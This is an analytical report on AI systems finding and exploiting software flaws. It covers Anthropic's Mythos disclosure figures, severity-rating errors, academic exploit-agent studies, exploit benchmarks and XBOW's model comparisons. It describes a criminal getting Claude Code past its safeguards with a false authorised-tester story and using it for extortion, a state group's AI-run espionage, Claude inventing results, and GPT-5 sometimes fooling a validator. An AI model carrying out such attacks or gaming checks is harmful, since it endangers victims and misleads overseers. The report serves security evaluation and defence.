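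Reports reach developers by two routes, so the stages don't form a simple funnel either. Outside firms reproduce some candidates, judge their severity and write them up. Anthropic sends others without an outside check, often because developers have asked for everything the model found. As of May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without an outside check, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). As of November, it was 3,225 of 5,087. "Acknowledged" means only that a developer replied.

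By November, developers had fixed about 12% of the flaws in these reports, but the rest could still be real. In May, Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, that it had missed some fixes released without an advisory, and that the developers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for the May reports, so the shortage of developers, and perhaps the low priority of many of the flaws, probably explains more of the delay.

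### Why the published counts differ

The model scanned over 1,000 projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives 281 as the number of projects that had received a report. Several accounts mixed up these numbers. Help Net Security, for example, wrote that Anthropic had used the model to scan 281 projects.

The two review counts for May also cover different severities. The dashboard's 1,900 reviewed candidates include all severities, while Anthropic's post counts the 1,752 reviewed candidates that Mythos had rated high or critical, of which reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real. The Hacker News (2026) paired the post's total of 6,202 candidates rated high or critical with the dashboard's 1,726 confirmations, which cover all severities.

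It also counted the 6,202 among the "more than ten thousand" serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced. In its post, Anthropic attributes the ten thousand to the partners' searches of their own software and counts the open-source flaws separately. Outsiders can check very few of the partners' finds. Mozilla's are a partial exception, because it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model.

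### Would the 90% hold for the rest?

By November, outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. The share of all candidates that are real flaws would be 57% if half of the remaining 31,590 are real, and 32% if a fifth are.

The software security company Echo, whose analysis Help Net Security reported, pointed out that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic says it prioritizes candidates rated high or critical. The unreviewed candidates may also have weaker evidence, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced. Some of the 31,590 may therefore be hypotheses without even a crash to support them, though nobody has tested this.

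The rate rose, though, as the firms worked through more candidates. Between May and November, they reviewed another 4,476 and confirmed 4,283, or 96%. If they had simply received the best candidates first, the rate should have fallen, so the rise is some evidence that the early figure wasn't just a result of selection. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was adding new candidates all the time, perhaps from better models, and could keep choosing the most promising ones.

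Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes those that someone had already reported and those that developers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker normally can't reach the code. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms confirming the flaws sometimes make mistakes, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. So the 94% means that security professionals agreed there was a real problem, even if the developers already knew about it or didn't think it worth fixing.

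Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings after an August update. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, which made him doubt the confirmation rate. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the finding duplicates a known issue, or when an edit to its details results in a new entry, so a withdrawal is weak evidence that a finding was false.

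The other discrepancies Garrity found are harder to explain. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed findings at the time, more than twice the number in its ledger. He also found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and he expected more such cases as unreported findings grew older.

### How the severity ratings held up

Mythos was much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 candidates that it had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62%. Another 493 were real but less serious. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 candidates with that rating and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. This assumes that reviewers would confirm the rest at the same rate.

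Developers judged the findings more harshly than the reviewers did. Garrity compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the developers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Echo compared the ratings for the 27 flaws that had received CVEs by May with the later ratings from developers and independent scorers.

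| Severity | Mythos's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated that of one. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks across many machines, as critical because an attacker could control other users' work. Temporal's developers scored it 2.3 out of 10. To use the flaw, an attacker would already need control of one area of the system, and that area would have to hold a privileged internal password. Mythos also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, as critical. An outside firm lowered this to high, and MinIO's developers lowered it to medium, because an attacker would already need an administrator's credentials and could only read data.

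These mistakes all arise because severity depends on how people set up the software and on what an attacker must already have, and the source code contains little information about either. Developers know these things better than a model does, but they may also prefer to see flaws in their own software as minor, so the true severity could be somewhat higher than their ratings. Still, a team that worked through the list in the model's order would often have started with the wrong flaws.

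### Reports that no person has checked

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at their developers' request and sends them the model's reports with no human review. The company's reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software libre* (2026), was that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, but its reviewers had checked and confirmed only about 6,000. Anthropic had already sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to developers who wanted them.

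The number of unreviewed reports on the dashboard had fallen to 3,225 in November. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reports that duplicated its own findings, along with some it had withdrawn. Developers had presumably spent time on some of the duplicates.

Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical that an early version of the scanner had produced in 48 projects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for a report, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He added that engineers have little left to do when a report includes a working exploit,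 because they can verify it right away.

curl joined the service at the end of October. On 5 November an automatic email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, and another 23 ordinary bugs. The table sets curl's verdicts on the 45, from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, beside those on the Mythos scan in May.

| Verdict by curl's developers | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
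|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Bug with no effect on security | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Outside firms confirm Anthropic's candidates at a rate close to 91%, but the curl results don't show that most of those confirmations would also turn out to be plain bugs. The firms mostly reviewed candidates with high ratings, while nearly all of curl's had low ones. Stenberg's team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

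Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He found them too long and noted that they described problems no user had ever run into. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but one report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

An 11% confirmation rate was below curl's average for 2026, so that average must have more than doubled from less than 5% the year before. By the time of Stenberg's November post, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years. Stenberg did not say how many of these came from AI, though he remarked that many people now have capable models and scaffolds. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings stayed so trivial.

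## Could systems that find flaws also attack through them?

Even a flaw that the software's developers have confirmed may be useless to an attacker. The systems that became known for finding flaws in 2024 and 2025 stopped at a crash or a harmless demonstration. Criminals and spies used AI to help them break into organisations in 2025, but they relied mostly on existing tools. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could write working exploits where the company's previous model had nearly always failed.

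### What lies between a crash and an attack

A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but an attacker also has to control what the program does next. ExploitBench, a language-model test that Anthropic has described, measures how far a model gets from a crash to full control. It uses 41 flaws that developers have already fixed in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chromium-based browsers. It divides the work into 16 capabilities, and software checks whether the model has gained each one. A model can gain some of them without producing an attack that would harm anyone.

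The work takes so many steps because developers assume that modern software contains flaws and build in protections against their use. These include canaries and storing data at a different place in memory each time a program starts. Suppose the parcel locker's program did this with the cell that records who is at the keypad. An overlong pickup code would still overwrite something, but the attacker couldn't know what. If a second flaw made the screen display part of the program's memory, the attacker could use that to locate the cell, then change the cell using the first flaw. Neither flaw would open a door alone. Using several flaws together is called chaining.

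Browsers add a sandbox, which confines a website's code so that an attacker who takes control of it can't reach the rest of the computer. To escape the sandbox, the attacker usually needs at least one more flaw.

An exploit that works on a test machine can still fail on a live one, which may run a different version of the software or sit behind a firewall. If it succeeds, the attacker may have reached only an unimportant computer, and must then find passwords and move through the network to something valuable. Security staff may notice and shut the attacker out. A hundred failed attempts, which would not matter on a test machine, would probably attract attention on a live one.

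| Case | What the system did | What an attacker would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | Crashed a test build of SQLite and explained the cause | A working exploit, and a way to feed SQL to someone's program |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists, August 2025 | Triggered flaws through harnesses that the organisers supplied | A working exploit, and a route to the faulty code in a running program |
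| XBOW, 2025 | Triggered flaws on live websites in harmless ways | A harmful use for the flaw and, for cross-site scripting, a victim to follow the link |

XBOW came closest to a real attack, partly because an attacker can exploit common website flaws without getting past a browser's or an operating system's memory protections.

### The experiments of 2024

Before any of these cases, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois tested whether AI agents could exploit 15 flaws that were already public. Their paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, uses "one-day" to mean a disclosed flaw that a particular system still contains. Most of the 15 were in web software, and the researchers rebuilt the vulnerable programs on isolated machines.

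The agent was only 91 lines of code around a language model. It had a browser, a command line and web search, and it could read each flaw's CVE description. With GPT-4, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries, and 40% of its individual runs succeeded. The same agent with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open models exploited none.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so the descriptions must have helped it carry out attacks as well as find flaws.

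Fang and colleagues also estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, based on an average of $3.52 per run and a 40% success rate. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but they didn't time any experts.

The 87% success rate is hard to interpret because the agent could search the web, and for some flaws it may have found a published explanation of the attack instead of working one out itself. It is less likely that GPT-4 recalled the attacks from its training data, since it succeeded on nine of the 11 flaws that became public after that data ended. Fang and colleagues left the prompt out of the public version of the paper and offered it on request, which made the result harder to check.

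Two months later, an overlapping group tried the harder problem of attacking without a description of the flaw. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, thought a single agent had trouble switching from one type of attack to another. They built a team in which one agent explored the website and made a plan, a second chose specialists, and the specialists tried the attacks. Five of the six specialists each worked with one type of flaw or a scanning tool, and the sixth was a general web hacker.

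Zhu and colleagues tested the team of agents on 14 web flaws too recent for GPT-4 to have seen in training, and checked that the agents didn't look the flaws up. The table gives the share of flaws each setup exploited within five tries. The second and third figures follow from the ratios they report.

| Setup | Flaws exploited within five tries |
|---|---|
| Team of GPT-4 agents, no description | 42% |
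| Single GPT-4 agent, no description | about 21% |
| Single GPT-4 agent, with description | about 76% |
| Two conventional vulnerability scanners | 0% |

Only 18% of the team's individual runs succeeded. When the researchers removed the planner and called the specialists at random, the success rate within five tries fell to a sixth.

The title overstates the result. All 14 flaws had public CVE entries, which the researchers withheld from the agents. *AutoPentest* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, objected that "zero-day" usually means a flaw that isn't publicly known. It also gives the result as 53% of 15 flaws, which seems to come from an earlier version of the zero-day paper.

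The conditions helped the agents in other ways. At least nine of the 14 flaws were of three types that the researchers had built specialist agents for, and the prompts included working logins where an attack needed them. But the agents did some searching themselves. In one run, an agent attacking a website program exploited a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry.

### Break-ins with AI's help in 2025

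Attackers don't need to find new flaws if old ones and stolen passwords work. The two main cases Anthropic disclosed in 2025 fit this pattern.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through networks. It also disguised an existing tool so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. It then sorted the stolen data, suggested how much each victim could pay and drafted the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

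The criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods and a false story about being an authorised security tester. Anthropic says the agent still made many of the decisions, such as how to get into a network and what to take.

The November case involved a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. A person gave Claude each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found.

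Human operators approved the move from scouting targets to attacking them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

That percentage understates the human contribution. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The group targeted 30 organisations, but CyberScoop mistakenly wrote that it had breached at least that many.

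The group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own software mostly connected these tools to Claude. Claude also produced false findings, such as passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. XBOW's engineers had solved a similar problem with validators, but the group apparently still needed people for much of the checking.

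Outsiders doubted how much the case proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attackers, so other organisations couldn't check whether they were victims. Klein said the company had shared such traces privately.

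Others questioned the motives of the hackers or of Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

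Anthropic disclosed that most of the attacks had failed and that Claude had invented results. A report written only to impress would probably have left these out, although Anthropic had an interest in making its model look powerful and its security team look capable. The doubts about how much the AI added are more serious than the doubts about whether the attacks happened. By Anthropic's own account, the group gained mainly speed and scale, and needed little advanced exploit development.

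### The Firefox test

As late as March 2026, Anthropic considered its model Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Anthropic then used these flaws to measure how well a model could write exploits.

According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the test, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and a copy of SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. It had to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of the model's choice, with five tries at each group, or 250 in all. *Section 3* of the same notes says that a crash the model could partly control earned half marks.

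*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had written only two working exploits.

According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Mythos Preview settled on the same two flaws in nearly every trial, even when it started from different crashes. The 181 successes therefore cover only a very small number of flaws, though the model's choices show some skill at recognising which flaws are most useful.

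The test was also easier than a real attack on Firefox, because the model started from known crashes and the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections. In the real browser, a successful exploit would have controlled only the code inside the sandbox and needed another flaw to get out. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still informative, because the earlier model had attacked the same software and found the crashes itself.

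### Exploits without a known crash

In another Anthropic test, the models had to find the crashes themselves. Anthropic ran them on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst result at each on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and gained complete control of ten fully patched programs.

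Ten out of about 610 is less than 2%, so most crashes still didn't lead to an exploit, even for a model this good at writing them. Mayhem happened to produce exploits for a similar share of bugs in its early experiment, although the programs and the definitions of success differed.

Linux's protections limited what Mythos Preview could do with the flaws it found. It found many in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them remotely. When it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two, three or four flaws.

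In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that took over the machine across a network, with no human help after the first request. FreeBSD was less well protected here because the affected code lacked the usual canary and the kernel's location in memory didn't vary. Carlini and colleagues said they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if the model hadn't written the exploit.

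The post concludes that protections that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly, while protections that create a hard barrier remain important. The Linux results support the claim about hard barriers. The claim about tedious protections is plausible, but the post describes no test that directly compared the two kinds.

Carlini and colleagues also report exploits for every major browser, including one that chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox. Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details private. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents so that it could later prove it had them at the time, but the fingerprints can't be used to show that the contents were correct.

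### The simulated company network

An exploit for one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. To test the other parts, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

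The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later version completed it in six of ten, and that the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Mythos Preview had also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, but each puzzle tests a skill in isolation.

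Long attacks are hard because small failure rates compound. If a model had one try at each of 32 steps, and every step succeeded independently with the same probability, it would need about 96% success per step to complete three attacks in ten (0.963³² is about 0.3), and about 98% to complete six in ten. A small gain in reliability could therefore double the number of completed attacks. These figures are only illustrations, because a real agent can retry or take another route.

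AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could carry out such attacks on "vulnerable networks" when people had explicitly told it to and given it network access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That is much more than any of the 2024 experiments demonstrated, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-kept network whose staff watch for intruders.

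In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents also reached real organisations' systems during security tests. That September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The ability to find flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so whether AI makes software safer depends on who uses it first and what they do with the results.

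Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but are now a standard way to make software safer. Developers can scan their code before release, when attackers have nothing to attack yet. They also know their own software and can build on their existing tests. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla engineers built their own scaffold on top of Firefox's fuzzing system. The engineers first used the scaffold with Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, watching the model's work and adjusting the instructions, and then ran many copies at once.

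Writing exploits can also help defenders. Models often rate flaws as more serious than they are, and a working exploit is good evidence that developers should fix that flaw first.

A single flaw may be enough to attack an ordinary website, but attacking well-protected software may require a chain of several flaws, and a defender can break the chain by fixing any of them. The common claim that a defender has to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one is therefore too simple for well-protected software, though it is closer to the truth for ordinary websites.

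A better argument for the attackers' advantage is that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until developers fix it and users install the fix. Developers already had a large backlog of unfixed reports in 2026. The fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

Suppose the locker company publishes the missing length check on 1 June, and a locker's owner installs it on 1 July. If an attacker needs three weeks to write an exploit from the published fix, the locker is exposed for about nine days. If a model can write the exploit in one day, the locker is exposed for 29 days.

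Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 published Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge people to install updates faster, and automatically where they can.

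Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gives some early evidence on whether defenders are keeping ahead of attackers. He compared large US technology companies that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian companies that didn't. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

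Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, so the fall in the share doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. Suppose a company used to disclose 100 flaws, of which attackers exploited six, and now discloses 250, of which attackers still exploit six. The share falls from 6% to 2.4%, a drop of 60%, because the company disclosed more flaws. The result is still encouraging, because disclosing so many flaws at once carried a real danger that attackers would exploit the extra ones, and they didn't do so in any visible numbers.

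The result also comes from a period when defenders had the model and attackers, as far as anyone knows, didn't. If both had it, how quickly it can write exploits from published fixes could matter much more. The companies in the study are large and can fix flaws quickly, so the result may not apply to a volunteer project or a hospital that installs updates twice a year.

### How much AI-enabled crime was there to see?

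Sceptics can also point out that little AI-enabled crime was visible in 2025. CyberScoop described GTG-1002 as the first publicly known case of state hackers successfully using this kind of AI framework. If AI had already made hacking much easier, one might expect more than a few documented campaigns.

The argument has some force against the more dramatic claims of that year. But a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model ran the tools that attacked them, especially when the tools are standard. Often only the company that supplies the model can tell, and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. Criminals also had methods that worked well enough without AI, so they may have been slow to change them.

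The survey *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) proposes assessing marginal risk, meaning the threats that AI creates or makes worse compared with what attackers could already do, separately at each of seven stages of an attack. This standard is more useful than counting the attacks that involve AI. By this standard, the 2025 cases are evidence of greater speed and scale at many stages, but not of any new kind of break-in.

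Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, state hackers, criminals and lone individuals had all adopted the approach the company had documented in GTG-1002, partly because anyone could now download similar frameworks. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks were. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, and argued that the greater danger came from AI speeding up every stage of an attack rather than from new exploits.

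One case involved cross-site scripting, a kind of flaw XBOW had often reported. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used such a flaw to get into a software company. With Claude's help, the attacker then took data belonging to thousands of the company's customers. The attacker also claimed to have collected HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two other companies while breaking into and extorting them.

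## How fast did the capability grow, and was it the models or the tools around them?

The simplest way to measure AI's progress at finding flaws would be to list the best-known finds by date. Meserole (2026) did roughly this in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee. He listed the SQLite flaw from the AI Cyber Challenge in summer 2024, 15 zero-days that UC Berkeley researchers found in spring 2025, and the 20 or so flaws that Google announced for Big Sleep that August. The next entry could be the 129,000 verified flaws that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is over 6,000 times Big Sleep's total from less than a year earlier.

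The models hadn't become 6,000 times better. Google's 20 flaws were in open-source programs, while the Glasswing partners were searching their own software, and some, such as Mozilla, had built their own scaffolds. The counting methods also differed, since Anthropic surveyed its partners and Google counted reports it had sent to other developers. The Berkeley figure has also changed from the 15 that Meserole took from the first version of a paper to 34 in the current version, after the researchers added a search with a newer model.

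A fixed group of organisations makes a better comparison. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, counted the high and critical flaws that 21 organisations published (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder than before.

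Researchers can measure the effects of models and tools separately by changing one and keeping the other fixed, but the two gains don't simply add up. In Google's Naptime tests, the tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.19 to 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.20 to 1.00. Switching from the older model to the newer one therefore raised the score by 0.01 without the tools and by 0.79 with them. Most of the improvement required both the newer model and the tools, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

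### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berkeley, describes the benchmark that AI companies have used most visibly to report progress. The researchers collected 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, which keeps the input that caused each crash and detects within a day when developers have fixed the flaw. The researchers searched that day's changes for the first one that stopped the input from causing a crash, which gave them the code just before and just after the fix. They then used GPT-4.1 to turn the programmer's note about the fix into a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.

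An agent receives the description, the code from before the fix and a runnable copy of the program. It has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. For the parcel locker, the description might be "the keypad routine copies the pickup code without checking its length". A code of five thousand characters would crash the old version but not the fixed one, so the agent would succeed. If an empty code crashed both versions, the agent would fail the task because it would have triggered some other flaw.

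This is easier than discovering a flaw, because the description tells the agent roughly where to look and what is wrong. The typical project in CyberGym has about 390,000 lines of code, and the typical fix changes seven of them. With the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws. Without it, the rate was 3.5%, although an agent that found a different flaw in the same program got no credit. *BountyBench* (2025), a smaller benchmark, has a similar gap between finding flaws and working on known ones. Of 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties, the best agent at detection found 12.5%, and the best agent at patching fixed 90%.

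The table gives some CyberGym scores. Wang and colleagues ran the three 2025 tests, and Anthropic reported the two 2026 scores, which are taken here from TechSpot.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with long reasoning (300 tasks only) | August 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66.6% |
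| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |

The best score therefore rose from under 20% to over 80% in about eleven months. Better models may not account for all of this rise. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues limited each agent to 100 steps and, to save money, mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning. Switching it on raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% in the same scaffold. But it helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, so it probably doesn't explain much of the later rise in Claude's scores.

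The newer scores are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6 instead of 66.6%, following a note in Anthropic's documentation for a later model. The same model therefore gains more than seven points, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead by almost half. Epoch AI considers the benchmark close to saturated, meaning the best models are near the highest achievable score. It judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. According to Anthropic, the newest models can crash the program in over 95% of the tasks if any crash counts.

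Models might also remember the old flaws from their training. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, and none of the four models tested did significantly worse on the newer ones. Nobody can repeat this check on a model whose training data runs past April 2025, because the benchmark contains no later flaws.

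The Berkeley researchers also made both comparisons that can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In one, they put GPT-4.1 into four scaffolds, two for general programming and two for hacking contests, with a budget of about $2 per task. The four had similar success rates but succeeded on different tasks. Their combined successes covered 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best single result. Some of that gain must come from having four attempts, since four runs of the same scaffold would probably also have solved more tasks than one.

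In the other comparison, the researchers kept one scaffold and changed the model. They gave agents the current code of 431 projects, without describing any flaws, and told them to find any they could. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. GPT-5 also had long reasoning switched on, so it probably used more computation per attempt. Even so, this is better evidence than the benchmark score that newer models were better at finding flaws, because these flaws were previously unknown and the researchers confirmed each one by hand.

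The security company Wiz published similar comparisons for models from 2026 in its *Cyber Model Arena*. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 47% of the tasks in Google's programming scaffold and 44.7% in Anthropic's. In Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.6%, while the newer Opus 4.7 scored 43.8%. Swapping one general-purpose scaffold for another seems to make little difference, and newer models don't always score higher.

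CyberGym does not test whether an agent can find or patch a flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) adds both steps, with 920 flaws that an agent has to find, reproduce and patch.

### XBOW's tests of new models

A scaffold made for one job can matter much more than a general one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's own tests suggested that the model was no better at hacking than its predecessor, o3. It did slightly worse on hacking puzzles and couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. The same model performed much better than those tests suggested when XBOW put it into its penetration-testing system.

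de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that the system's score on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The previous engine had been what XBOW calls an alloy, a combination of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. XBOW also repeated a run on live websites from HackerOne that it had made the week before. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time. It typically needed 17 steps to build an exploit instead of 24. In tests for flaws that expose files, false positives fell from 18% to none, although GPT-5 sometimes fooled the validator for cross-site scripting.

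XBOW sells this system, and it chose both the benchmark and the results to publish. The comparison is still useful because the company says it changed only the model. As in the Naptime results, the gain from a better model depended on the scaffold around it. De Moor and Ziegler pointed out that OpenAI had called its own results a probable lower bound for this reason.

Some new models made XBOW's system worse. The first reasoning models tended to reason too long before examining anything. An agent using one of them, DeepSeek R1, reasoned for many minutes and concluded that a website had a flaw before sending it any requests. It then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong.

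In *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)*, Kellogg (2025) estimated the scores of earlier models by eye from XBOW's chart. He read about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32% for Gemini 2.5 and 40% for the two combined, then 45% for the next Claude Sonnet and 55% when XBOW combined it with Gemini. His readings are imprecise, as he put GPT-5 at 85% when XBOW's figure was 79%. If they are about right, combining two existing models added eight to ten points to the better model's score, while the next Claude Sonnet scored about 20 points more than the one before it. Engineers could therefore improve the system noticeably without waiting for a new model, but most of the rise in 2025 came with new models.

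In April 2026, XBOW published another comparison, this time of the share of known flaws that its system missed. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, gave these figures:

| Model | Share of known flaws missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% |

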